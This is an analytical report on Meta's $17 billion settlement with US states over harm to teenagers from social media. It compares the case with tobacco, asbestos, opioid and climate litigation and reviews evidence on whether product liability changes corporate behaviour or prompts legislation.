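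Meta is guaranteed to pay ten instalments of about $1.17 billion, plus $75 million for the states' costs and $459 million for older privacy claims. PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* reports that Meta's revenue was $201 billion in 2025, so each instalment is about 0.6 per cent of that year's revenue. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the ten instalments are worth about $9 billion today. The states must also report at least half of Meta's payments as restitution, which is generally tax-deductible. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, deducting half of the guaranteed instalments would save Meta about $1.2 billion.

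Unlike the tobacco payments, these sums do not vary with use of the product, so any change in Meta's behaviour must come from the conduct terms. The agreement suggests uses for the money, such as crisis lines and after-school programmes, but does not require them. The states thus repeated a weakness of the tobacco settlement instead of following the opioid settlements' 85 per cent rule.

### Why Meta would pay more if its competitors join

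A platform that limits teenagers' use may lose them to another platform, so the settlement makes some of its terms depend on TikTok, YouTube and Snap.

| | Meta alone | If all three competitors accept equivalent duties |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour per app, two hours in total |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of these limits | Five years | Up to the full ten-year term |
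| Maximum payment | $12.2 billion | $17.2 billion, if the most profitable competitors also pay |

Meta agreed to pay more if its competitors accept limits, which could make financial sense. Suppose Meta loses $1 billion a year if every platform limits teenagers, but $3 billion if it acts alone, because some of its users move to TikTok, which gains $2 billion. Meta would not volunteer to go first. But once the states have forced it to accept limits, it is $2 billion a year better off if TikTok has to accept them too. If Meta paid the states an extra $500 million a year for that result, it would still come out $1.5 billion a year ahead.

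TikTok, by contrast, has good reason to hold out, because settling would take it from gaining $2 billion a year to losing $1 billion. Only the states can change this, by threatening TikTok with a larger loss in court, and the extra $5 billion gives them a reason to do so. Fortune (2026) reports that on the day of the settlement, Connecticut's attorney general told TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, "You're next."

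The arrangement is fragile because any one competitor can block it. If Snap refuses the stricter limits, they do not apply, even if TikTok and YouTube have accepted them. Competitors can adopt the limits voluntarily or be bound by a settlement or law, but they must also meet similar age-check requirements and undergo at least five years of audits. Meta owes the extra money only if every competitor with annual profits above $10 billion also pays the state at least as much as Meta's contingent share. A large new social platform would have to join as well. However, the agreement leaves out messaging services, video games and AI chatbots, so teenagers could move to those without changing Meta's obligations.

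Keller knows of no precedent for the clause, which she describes as a company paying officials a "bounty" to impose particular rules on its competitors. By her figures, the average participant would receive about $98 million more if the conditions are met. An attorney general might therefore press TikTok to copy Meta's terms even where different ones would protect its users better. Swift and Dinzeo (2026) add, in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, that the deal could help Meta by bringing its rivals under the same rules while leaving its recommendation business largely intact. Investors may have agreed, as Meta's shares rose about 1 per cent on the day and Snap's fell more than 8 per cent (Net Influencer, 2026).

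TikTok responded about a month later by settling with Alabama alone. It will pay $116.2 million initially, plus $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle with it. Keller considers TikTok's product commitments weak compared with Meta's. If other states accept similar terms, they will get TikTok's money sooner, but they could lose the $5 billion if those terms don't count as equivalent to Meta's. Each company is in effect offering the states money to spread its own version of the rules.

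### Does the settlement leave out too much?

Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement does not address infinite scroll. EPIC objects that it leaves Meta's data practices alone. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, replies that any settlement is a compromise and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied with one. The daily limit also caps scrolling, though a teenager can still spend two hours in an endless feed. The states also obtained default time limits and night-time blocks, which they might not have obtained even by winning at trial, because Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that Section 230 barred design claims over the absence of these features.

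Another complaint is that the settlement relies on parents. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, argues that companies should make products safe from the start instead of expecting parents to police their children. The criticism is fair for the feed and autoplay settings, which stay as they are unless a teenager or parent changes them. It applies less to the time limit and the night-time block, which protect children even if their parents do nothing. However, many parents may agree to loosen the time limit when their children ask.

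The scientific evidence is a more basic problem. Techdirt argues that the jury verdicts rest on a view of social media addiction that many experts reject. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, found that technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in teenagers' well-being across three large surveys. Some teenagers could be seriously harmed even if the average effect is small, but it would be hard to show which ones. The states answered that they had accused Meta of deception, and a company can mislead the public about a risk whose size is uncertain. Deception may justify a penalty or a warning, but a two-hour limit makes sense only if less use is better for teenagers. Meta settled without admitting anything, which ended the trial before the jury could weigh the evidence.

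The free-speech objection concerns people who were not parties to the case. Keller argues that the First Amendment would bar many of these rules if a legislature passed them, and that private settlements let governments avoid that limit. Meta can give up its own right to object, but it is less clear that it can give up the rights of a 17-year-old who wants to follow the news at 1 a.m., or of an adult who has to pass an age check. Users had no real chance to object before Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal. She did so on the day she received it, after questioning the lawyers about its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

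Supporters reply that the rules govern how an app works, not what anyone may say. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that by asking the court to approve the terms, Meta had admitted that the law can regulate platform design. The agreement offers little support for her claim, since it contains a denial of any liability and a statement that it sets no precedent outside the participating states.

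### Compliance and the remaining lawsuits

The settlement took effect on 27 August 2026, but by early December none of its main product deadlines had passed. Meta has until late December to introduce the pauses and the alternative feed, until late February 2027 for most other changes, and until August 2027 for the age checks. The settlement's effect on teenagers' use or health is therefore still unknown. In November nearly all the attorneys general urged Congress to pass stronger protections for children online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

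The settlement releases Meta only from the states' own claims. Individuals, school districts, cities and tribes can continue their suits, but they cannot use it as evidence that Meta did anything wrong. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta's attempt to stop its losses from these suits "won't work". Jury selection began in Los Angeles on 28 October for a trial of two more individual claims, against Meta and Snap, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*. The next school district case, brought by Tucson, Arizona, is due in January 2027.

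Meta's appeal of the $6 million verdict may matter more than either trial, because it could test whether plaintiffs can avoid Section 230 by suing over design. If the appeals courts rule that they can't, many individuals and school districts will lose their main claim. Meta would still have to keep its agreement with the states, just as the pharmacy chains' opioid settlements survived the Ohio ruling.

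## Why do these cases take decades, and do they help or hinder legislation?

Meta settled with the states four years after the first lawsuits accusing social media companies of addicting children. The main tobacco settlement came 44 years after the first smoker sued, and the asbestos and opioid cases each took a little over 20 years. Climate plaintiffs first sued 22 years ago and have not yet won any money from a fossil fuel company. Legislatures have often been just as slow. Lawsuits have sometimes pushed them to act and sometimes led them to protect the companies.

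### How long each case took

| | Strong evidence of harm | First suit | First major trial win to survive appeal | Main settlement | Peak of the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1950 | 1954 | 2000 | 1998 | Early 1960s (share of adults who smoked) |
| Asbestos | 1930 | 1966 | 1973 | 1988 (Manville trust opened) | 1973 (US consumption) |
| Opioids | 2006 | 2001 | None clear-cut | 2022 | 2012 (prescriptions per person) |
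| Climate | 1995 | 2004 | None | None | No clear global peak yet |
| Social media | Disputed | 2022 | None yet | 2026 | Unknown |

Deciding when the evidence became strong involves some judgement. Large studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. A British government report found in 1930 that asbestos dust scarred workers' lungs. CDC researchers documented the national rise in deaths from prescription opioids in 2006, and the UN's climate science panel concluded in 1995 that humans were probably influencing the climate. Counting from these dates, settlement took 48 years for tobacco, 58 for asbestos and 16 for opioids. But 1964 would also be a reasonable starting point for tobacco and asbestos, because that year the US Surgeon General reported on smoking and Irving Selikoff published a study of cancer among American insulation workers. Starting from 1964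 cuts the gap to 34 years for tobacco and 24 for asbestos.

The tobacco settlement came about 35 years after the smoking rate peaked. Total cigarette sales kept rising until about 1981 because the population was growing, but that was 17 years before the settlement. The Manville trust opened 15 years after asbestos use peaked, and the main opioid settlements took effect 10 years after prescribing peaked. None of these settlements can have started the declines, though the lawsuits that led to them may have helped.

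Plaintiffs did not need a lasting victory in court to get a settlement. The tobacco companies settled with the states two years before Florida's highest court restored a $750,000 award to Grady Carter, the first smoker to collect money after a trial. Opioid companies also settled nationally before appeal courts overturned two of the largest awards against them.

Most of the 44 years of tobacco litigation passed before any state sued. *Does Mass Product Tort Litigation Facilitate or Hinder Social Legislative Reform?* (Quinn, 2012) describes one wave of smokers' suits from 1954 to 1973 and another from 1983 to 1992. After Mississippi sued in May 1994, the national settlement took only four and a half years. The second wave of opioid suits took about eight years, and the states' case against Meta took less than three. The earlier suits still helped, because governments relied on evidence that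 those plaintiffs had uncovered.

These five cases are also a biased sample, because they became famous for their size, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical mass tort takes or how often one succeeds. Litigation that ends quickly gets less attention. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 after a clinical trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks, and agreed to pay $4.85 billion about three years later. Litigation that fails is also easy to forget. Teenagers sued McDonald's over obesity in 2002, lost their bid for a class action in 2010, and never obtained a large settlement.

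### Where the time goes

Asbestos lawsuits are delayed partly because people exposed to asbestos have little to sue over until they fall ill. By contrast, many people who blame social media for depression or an eating disorder were still young when they sued.

Proving causation in court can take much longer than establishing it scientifically. In 2005, 41 years after the Surgeon General linked smoking to cancer, a Scottish judge ruled against the widow of Alfred McTear, who had smoked heavily since 1964 and died of lung cancer. Quinn recounts that Imperial Tobacco denied that smoking caused cancer at all, and that the judge found the widow had not proved that smoking caused her husband's cancer.

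A well-funded defence can end a case before a court decides it. Joe Hale, a lawyer in Portsmouth, Ohio, was the first to sue Purdue over OxyContin. According to Engstrom and Rabin, he faced six or eight Purdue lawyers at each hearing and dropped the suit just before trial. Giving up was rational for him, but the next plaintiff had to start again.

Companies can also argue for years over which court should hear a case and whether federal law blocks it. The *Cipollone* tobacco suit began in 1983, but the Supreme Court did not decide until 1992 which claims federal cigarette-labelling law blocked. The Court allowed claims of fraud, conspiracy and broken promises, but barred many based on inadequate warnings. These disputes help defendants most when they come before discovery, as in Boulder's climate suit, because the plaintiff gets none of the internal documents that tend to lead to settlements.

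Pooling the suits in an MDL adds a delay that varies widely.

| MDL | Created | Main settlement | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | February 2005 | November 2007 | 2 years 9 months |
| Opioids | December 2017 | July 2021 (distributors and Johnson & Johnson) | 3 years 7 months |
| Social media | October 2022 | August 2026 (states and Meta) | 3 years 10 months |
| 3M military earplugs | April 2019 | August 2023 | 4 years 4 months |
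| Firefighting foam containing PFAS | December 2018 | June 2023 (water systems) | 4 years 6 months |
| Johnson & Johnson talc | October 2016 | July 2026 (proposed) | 9 years 9 months |
| Asbestos | July 1991 | None covering all claims | Received new cases for 20 years |

The Vioxx litigation was relatively simple because there was one manufacturer, the product was already off the market, and a clinical trial had measured the risk. Johnson & Johnson's bankruptcy attempts delayed the talc cases. Settlements also leave some plaintiffs waiting, as in 2023, when the foam settlements paid water systems rather than people with cancer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform counted more than 15,000 claims against PFAS manufacturers in 2025. The opioid multidistrict litigation was still open in late 2026.

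### Why social media moved faster

Some of these delays have shortened since the tobacco cases. Law firms that made money from tobacco and opioid suits can now pay for long lawsuits, and attorneys general have experience negotiating together. Plaintiffs may also get internal documents sooner. Smokers waited four decades for such evidence, but Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked thousands of pages in 2021, before most of the social media suits began.

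The states suing Meta also avoided some of the slowest arguments. Most filed in federal court, partly because they were suing under a federal children's privacy law, so they had no reason to spend years fighting a move from state court. Their deception claims did not require proof that Meta had caused any particular person's harm. Meta was also rich enough to settle without going bankrupt.

Appeals over preemption and the choice of court have not become quicker, as the climate cases show. The social media litigation also looks slower if measured from the product's launch. Instagram launched in 2010, so someone who joined at 13 that year was about 29 when Meta settled, too old to benefit from the company's new limits on teenagers.

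### The tobacco bill that died in 1998

Congress was slow to regulate tobacco too, and at times stopped others from doing so. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission ordered cigarette makers to warn that smoking could cause death from cancer. The next year Congress replaced that warning with a label saying only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". A second law, which Quinn dates to 1969, banned broadcast advertising and strengthened the label, but stopped states from requiring their own warnings. That gave the companies their preemption defence in *Cipollone*. Congress also exempted tobacco from several health laws and supported tobacco prices from 1938 to 2004, according to Luff in *Regulating Tobacco Through Litigation*.

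The $368.5 billion deal of June 1997 would have let Congress regulate the tobacco industry with the companies' consent. The FDA could have gradually lowered the nicotine in cigarettes, and the companies would have paid more if smoking among young people did not fall on schedule. In return, the companies wanted a ban on class actions and punitive damages, and a yearly cap on what courts could make them pay. Only Congress could grant these protections, because they would take rights away from smokers who had not agreed to the deal.

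Many public health advocates thought the deal was too generous to the companies. In 1998 Senator John McCain introduced a tougher bill that would have cost the companies $516 billion. Viscusi and Hersch report that late drafts also dropped the limits on lawsuits. The companies then had no reason to support the bill and spent heavily to defeat it. On 17 June the bill won 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 it needed to go forward.

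The states and companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement five months later. Smokers kept their full right to sue, but the agreement was softer than the 1997 deal, which some advocates had rejected as too soft. It had weaker advertising limits, no penalties for missing targets on youth smoking and no role for the FDA.

The FDA had already tried to act alone. In 1996 it issued rules on selling and marketing tobacco to young people. Engstrom and Rabin note that the agency justified the rules with three decades of internal company documents, many of which had come out in litigation. The Supreme Court struck the rules down in 2000 because Congress had not given the FDA power over tobacco. Congress granted that power in 2009 and told the FDA to reissue the 1996 rules with few changes. The law also lets the agency reduce nicotine, though not to zero, much as the 1997 deal had proposed.

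Viscusi and Hersch trace the 2009 law to the failed attempt to settle the state lawsuits through Congress. The similar terms of the law and the proposed settlement, along with the FDA's use of litigation documents, support their account, but the lawsuits alone were not enough to get the law passed. President George W. Bush had threatened to veto a similar bill in 2008, and the law passed the next year under a new president. It also had the support of Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company. According to Quinn, Congress exempted menthol from a ban on flavoured cigarettes to keep that support.

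### Why the asbestos fund failed

The Supreme Court said in both *Amchem* and *Ortiz* that asbestos claims called for a solution from Congress. The most serious attempt was a 2005 Senate bill sponsored by Republican Arlen Specter and Democrat Patrick Leahy. It would have ended most asbestos suits and created a $140 billion fund, paid for by companies and their insurers. Victims would have received fixed amounts without having to prove fault.

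Many opponents doubted that the fund's $140 billion would be enough. The Congressional Budget Office expected valid claims to cost between $120 billion and $150 billion, but one private estimate was more than twice the size of the fund. Similar forecasts for the Manville trust had already proved badly wrong. If the money ran out, victims would go unpaid or taxpayers might have to rescue the fund.

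The companies could not agree on how to divide the cost. A company with thousands of claims might save money by joining the fund, while one with few claims or good insurance could pay more than it would in court. Trial lawyers and many unions and victims' groups opposed the loss of jury trials. In February 2006 the bill failed on a budget objection, with 58 of the 60 votes it needed.

The lawsuits helped create demand for the fund, but they also made the bill to establish it harder to pass. By 2005, the lawsuits had given thousands of companies, insurers, law firms and claimants a good idea of how much they could expect to pay or receive through the courts. Each could compare that amount with the bill's terms and oppose the bill if it would leave them worse off.

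### Do lawsuits prompt legislation?

Engstrom and Rabin argue that litigation can help bring about legislation. It attracts press coverage and uncovers evidence, which can turn the public against an industry and make it easier for politicians to regulate it. Minnesota and earlier plaintiffs uncovered some 35 million pages of tobacco documents, most of them in Minnesota's case. Philip Morris was the second most admired company in the United States in a 1990 survey, but had the worst reputation in a different survey in 1999.

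Public opinion of opioid companies seems to have changed in a similar way. In 2016, 10 per cent of Americans told pollsters that drug companies were mainly responsible for painkiller abuse. In 2019, 63 per cent said the companies deserved a great deal of the blame for the opioid crisis. The change was probably smaller than the gap between these figures, because the second question let people blame several groups at once.

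Congress passed major opioid laws in 2016 and 2018, and more than a dozen states limited first prescriptions. Engstrom and Rabin doubt that these laws would have passed without the lawsuits, but they admit the link is hard to prove. Deaths were rising so fast that legislators had good reason to act anyway, and most of the governments that sued did so only after Congress passed the first law.

Lawsuits do not automatically inform the public. A federal database records where every prescription opioid pill went, and the judge in the opioid multidistrict litigation gave the plaintiffs its data but ordered them to keep it secret. The public saw the figures only because news organisations went to court and won in 2019.

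Luff compares courts with legislatures and agencies, and concludes that courts have been better at producing information about tobacco and at overcoming political obstacles to regulation. But he estimates that the litigation makes the industry bear only about a twentieth of tobacco's $193 billion yearly cost to society. He assumes that tobacco needs more regulation, and leaves aside whether courts are entitled to provide it.

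### Do they bypass voters?

Critics mainly object that these settlements bypass legislatures. Viscusi and Hersch point out that no state legislature voted to ratify the tobacco agreement, although it worked as a tax. They add that such deals can raise taxes but never lower them. Alabama's deputy attorney general, William Pryor, advised against suing, arguing that if the state wanted to tax tobacco, the legislature should do it.

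Morriss and colleagues emphasise that agencies have to answer to elected politicians when they write unpopular rules. The federal workplace safety agency, for example, had to abandon its rules on repetitive strain injuries. By contrast, a judge reviewing a settlement often hears only from people who want it approved.

These are good reasons to examine settlements more closely, but voters still have some influence. Forty-three states elect their attorney general. State legislatures also passed the escrow laws that protected the tobacco payments. Legislatures could have refused, but that would have put their own state's money at risk.

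Lawsuits might also take pressure off legislators by making a problem look solved. Congress passed no major tobacco law for eleven years after the 1998 settlement. The Senate had already rejected the McCain bill before the settlement, so the settlement did not cause that failure, but it may have made Congress less eager to try again.

Quinn compares the United States with the United Kingdom and concludes that litigation hinders reform. British smokers have never won a significant case against a tobacco company, yet Britain limited tar in cigarettes from 1992, banned most tobacco advertising in 2002 and passed a law in 2006 making workplaces smoke-free. Congress did not give the FDA power over what goes into cigarettes until 2009.

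The comparison shows that a country can regulate tobacco strictly without mass litigation, but not that litigation held the United States back. Quinn himself attributes much of the difference to British politicians' greater willingness to regulate, and some of Britain's rules implemented European Union directives. He also cites a study of votes in Congress from 1980 to 2000, which found that tobacco companies' campaign donations had little effect and that legislators' own views mattered more. If so, American legislators would probably have been reluctant to regulate tobacco even without the lawsuits. Smoking rates in the two countries were also similar in 2023, at 11.9 per cent of adults in Britain and 10.8 per cent in the United States.

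### When legislatures protect the industry

Lawsuits can also lead a legislature to side with the defendants. Some of the resulting laws and bills give injured people another way to get compensation, while others only block their claims.

| Law or proposal | Protection for companies | What would replace the lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine injury law, 1986 | Claims go first to a federal programme, and design claims are barred | No-fault compensation, funded by a tax on each dose |
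| Tobacco deal, 1997 (failed) | No class actions or punitive damages, and a yearly cap | FDA regulation, marketing limits and $368.5 billion |
| Asbestos fund, 2005–06 (failed) | Most suits barred | A $140 billion no-fault fund |
| Gun industry law, 2005 | Most suits over criminal misuse barred | Nothing |
| Fossil fuel bill, 2026 (proposed) | Climate suits and state climate superfund laws barred | No compensation |

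The vaccine law followed a wave of suits blaming the whooping cough vaccine for brain damage in children. According to a later Supreme Court opinion, plaintiffs filed nine suits against the vaccine's makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making it, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Later research largely did not support the link.

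Congress had good reason to intervene, because a shortage of vaccines could have killed many more children than the alleged side effects. Under the 1986 law, a family does not have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time after vaccination, the programme usually presumes that the vaccine caused it. The programme has paid out more than $5 billion.

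The gun law offered victims no such alternative. From 1998, more than 30 cities and counties sued gun makers, many of them using public nuisance claims and other arguments like those in the tobacco suits. Congress responded in 2005 by barring most suits over crimes committed with guns, including suits already in court. It made exceptions for defective guns and for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. In 2022, families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing exception to obtain $73 million from the insurers of Remington, which made the rifle. But in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out Mexico's suit against American gun companies. Engstrom and Rabin give guns as an example of litigation that backfired.

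The oil industry's allies have used the gun law as a model. In 2025, sixteen Republican attorneys general proposed a similar shield for fossil fuel companies, according to the Center for Climate Integrity's *Big Oil Immunity Bill Will Be Considered in House Committee Wednesday*. In April 2026, Representative Harriet Hageman introduced one, U.S. Congress' *Stop Climate Shakedowns Act of 2026* (2026), which would prohibit liability for harm from the use of energy companies' products. The bill would also end pending cases and cancel state climate superfund laws, according to Consumer Choice Center's *Climate Lawfare Liability Shield Comes at the Right Time in Congress*, a statement supporting it.

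A House committee scheduled the bill for 16 September, less than three weeks before the Supreme Court heard Boulder's case. Gustin (2026), in *Congressional Republicans Aim to Shield Fossil Fuel Companies From Climate Lawsuits*, notes that the Trump administration was rolling back federal limits on greenhouse gases at the same time. Sterling (2026), in *Congress, just voted out, clears major hurdle on bill making oil companies*, reports that a broader bill that would give oil companies immunity cleared a major hurdle in Congress in late November, but the article comes from a little-known news site.

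The Consumer Choice Center calls the climate suits "regulation-by-litigation". The bill would address the complaint that judges and attorneys general are making national policy, because Congress has the authority to decide that fuel companies should not pay for climate damage. But critics of these lawsuits usually argue that legislation could deal with the harm better, and this bill would neither reduce emissions nor compensate anyone. Ten governors and the National Association of Counties oppose it, partly because it would leave local taxpayers with the cost.

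## Does liability change what companies do, or only who pays?

Studies suggest that liability makes some products safer and drives some useful ones off the market. Some of this evidence comes from cases where a legislature protected an industry from lawsuits, which let researchers compare how people behave with and without the threat of liability. In hospitals, liability's effect on safety is too small or inconsistent to measure reliably. Most of this research concerns sudden injuries or injuries whose causes are fairly easy to trace, so it may overstate what liability can do about slow, widespread harms.

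### Does liability discourage new products?

Liability can give companies a reason to design safer products, though companies often argue that it punishes innovation. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to firm size by 15 per cent. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which fits the idea that firms were trying to make products safer. At very high liability costs, the effect turned negative. The study compares different firms at about the same time, so the results could partly reflect innovative firms paying more for insurance because their products are new.

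Medical implants show how liability can drive out useful products. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its implants. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Patients with silicone breast implants also sued silicone suppliers. Implants brought these suppliers little revenue, so a growing number stopped selling materials to makers of all kinds of implants.

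In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign firms, which had easier access to foreign suppliers, and this suggests that patients' fear of implants was not the only cause and that the shortage of materials mattered too. Congress exempted most material suppliers from liability in 1998, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract the injuries those devices might have caused.

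Suits against the manufacturers themselves seem to do less damage. In a later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) examined 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. During multidistrict litigation over a type of device, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants were roughly 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of a new product of that type. Competitors' applications fell by about half as much. The decline did not spread to other types of device, and applications recovered from about the second year after the litigation ended.

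The devices that firms introduced during and after the litigation also seem to have been safer. They had fewer reports of deaths and injuries, and these made up a smaller share of all reported problems. But Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so the number of reports could have fallen because fewer people used them. Patent data avoid this problem, and they also suggest that firms did more work on safety.

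### Small aircraft after 1994

American makers of small aircraft once faced lawsuits over any plane they had ever built, including some from the 1930s that were still flying. Their annual sales fell from about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to 928 in 1994. That year Congress barred most product liability claims over aircraft that were at least 18 years old and had fewer than 20 seats. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) cites figures showing that a typical manufacturer's lawsuits fell from as many as 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. Cessna and Beech, which had left the market because of liability, started making small planes again.

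The age limit also allowed an unusually clean test of how liability affects owners and pilots. When a plane turns 18, its owner loses the right to sue the manufacturer but its design stays the same, so any sudden change in accidents should come from owners and pilots. *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post by Tabarrok on the blog Marginal Revolution, reports that the end of liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6 per cent in the probability of an accident. Owners flew these planes less often, especially at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

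This result is surprising because a pilot's own life is at stake whether or not his family can sue Cessna. It shows that liability can make users less careful. It doesn't show that manufacturers ignore liability, because the study deliberately held their design decisions constant and makers of new planes still faced 18 years of possible claims.

Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by keeping old planes in use. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) found that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986, and blamed them for a 90 per cent fall in sales of new planes. They estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some people to buy home-built planes, which crash more often. Recession and high interest rates also hurt the industry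 in the early 1980s, so liability probably does not explain the whole fall in sales. But the mechanism is plausible. A risky product can be worth keeping on the market if people would otherwise use something more dangerous.

### Why malpractice suits have so little measurable effect

Many American states have capped the damages that patients can recover for pain and suffering. If liability makes doctors more careful, injuries should rise after a state introduces a cap. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no link between the risk of a lawsuit and the quality of care. An editorial published with it, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objects that the review may have hidden real effects by pooling minor legal changes with other measures of risk, such as insurance premiums.

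Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 findings and also concluded that caps generally did not harm patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members would benefit from caps, supported their research. The review describes an extreme test in military hospitals, where active-duty patients cannot sue their doctors. These doctors ordered fewer diagnostic procedures, and a study of births found no clear effect on patients' health.

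The main evidence on the other side is from *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), which found more preventable injuries in hospitals after states introduced caps. An early version compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not. Preventable injuries rose by 10 to 15 per cent in the states with caps, according to Nora Freeman Engstrom's review on the legal research site Jotwell. The increase was gradual and did not show up in deaths, so studies that looked only at deaths soon after a reform could have missed it. However, the data came from hospital billing records, and some other change in those five states may explain the increase.

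Engstrom gives good reasons to expect malpractice liability to have a weak effect on doctors. Only about 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence sue, and a careless doctor's insurance premium usually stays the same. In the deterrence formula, the chance of being held liable (q) is tiny, and the insurer pays the damages (D). The hospital studies are therefore little evidence of how liability affects a manufacturer that expects thousands of claims and has to pay them itself.

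The clinical standard that the law sets for doctors may matter more than how much they have to pay. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found evidence that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher standard, but found no measurable effect from caps on damages. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement came in areas where care had been poor, which is where a higher standard would require the most change.

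Studies of accidents in general are harder to interpret. Rubin and Shepherd found that state limits on liability adopted between 1981 and 2000 were associated with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding motor vehicle accidents. They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper. But one type of limit was associated with more deaths, and states that adopted limits may have differed from other states in ways the study could not measure.

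### Did lawsuits make 3M and Bayer withdraw their products?

In July 2021 Bayer announced that it would remove glyphosate from its American home-garden weedkillers, starting in 2023. Glyphosate was the active ingredient in Roundup, which Bayer had acquired when it bought Monsanto in 2018. 3M announced in December 2022 that it would stop making PFAS by the end of 2025 (3M, 2022). Both companies were facing mass litigation, but only Bayer gave the litigation as its reason.

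| | Bayer and glyphosate | 3M and PFAS |
|---|---|---|
| Early suits | 2015, after the World Health Organization's cancer agency called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic" | Minnesota sues in 2010 |
| Federal suits combined | October 2016 | December 2018 |
| Large payments before the decision | Up to $10.9 billion, announced in June 2020 | $850 million to Minnesota in 2018 |
| Regulation at the time | EPA had found in 2020 that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer | EPA and the European Union were preparing strict limits |
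| Decision to withdraw | July 2021 | December 2022 |
| Afterwards | Supreme Court bars many claims in June 2026 | At least $10.3 billion for water systems in June 2023; EPA drinking water limits in April 2024 |

Liability very probably caused Bayer's decision to stop selling glyphosate for home gardens. No federal regulator was forcing the change, and Bayer said it was acting only to manage litigation risk. Home gardeners had brought most of the recent claims. Bayer kept selling glyphosate to farmers, who use far more of it, which suggests the company had not concluded that it was dangerous.

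It is much less clear that the change made anyone safer. Scientists and regulators disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer. Some of the new garden products contain diquat, a weedkiller that the European Union stopped approving in 2018, partly because of the risk to bystanders. The lawsuits gave Bayer a reason to avoid the chemical people were suing over, whether or not the replacement was safer.

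In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, decided on 25 June 2026, the Supreme Court removed much of the legal threat. A Missouri court had awarded more than $1 million to a man who argued that Roundup should have carried a cancer warning, according to the law firm Frantz Ward (2026). The Court reversed the judgment 7–2. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that federal pesticide law stops states from adding to the EPA's labelling requirements, which the claim would have done by forcing Monsanto to add a warning. The decision concerned warnings, so it does not necessarily bar claims that the product's design was defective.

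The Court relied on *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which had blocked many state claims over medical devices that had passed the FDA's most stringent review. Galasso and Luo found that litigation over those devices fell significantly after *Riegel*, compared with other high-risk devices. Roundup suits may now fall too. Bayer had already paid billions of dollars and changed its garden products under the threat of claims that the Court now says federal law often bars. If Bayer changed the products only because of that threat, it could now put glyphosate back in them.

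The cause of 3M's exit is harder to identify. 3M said its reasons were planned regulation in Europe and the United States, customers' interest in alternatives, and the burden of PFAS on its business results. It did not list lawsuits, but a company defending thousands of claims has good reason not to. The timing fits both lawsuits and regulation as explanations, since 3M announced the exit six months before the first trial over contaminated public water was due and shortly before the EPA and several European countries published their proposed restrictions.

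3M's figures show why even a modest new risk could have been enough to make it stop producing PFAS. The business had sales of about $1.3 billion a year and earned about $210 million before depreciation, interest and tax, a margin of roughly 16 per cent. 3M expected to record $1.3 billion to $2.3 billion in charges for leaving, but 70 to 80 per cent of that would require no cash payment. Closing the factories could not reduce what 3M owed for past pollution. But the business was no longer worth keeping if another year of production would have added more than $210 million in expected claims, clean-up and compliance costs.

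3M had also abandoned an earlier generation of PFAS, announcing its decision in 2000 after pressure from the EPA. The Cullman Times' *3M to end manufacture and use of ‘forever chemicals’ by 2025* (2022) attributes that decision to concerns about toxicity. The decision came ten years before Minnesota sued, so 3M did not need mass litigation to make it stop.

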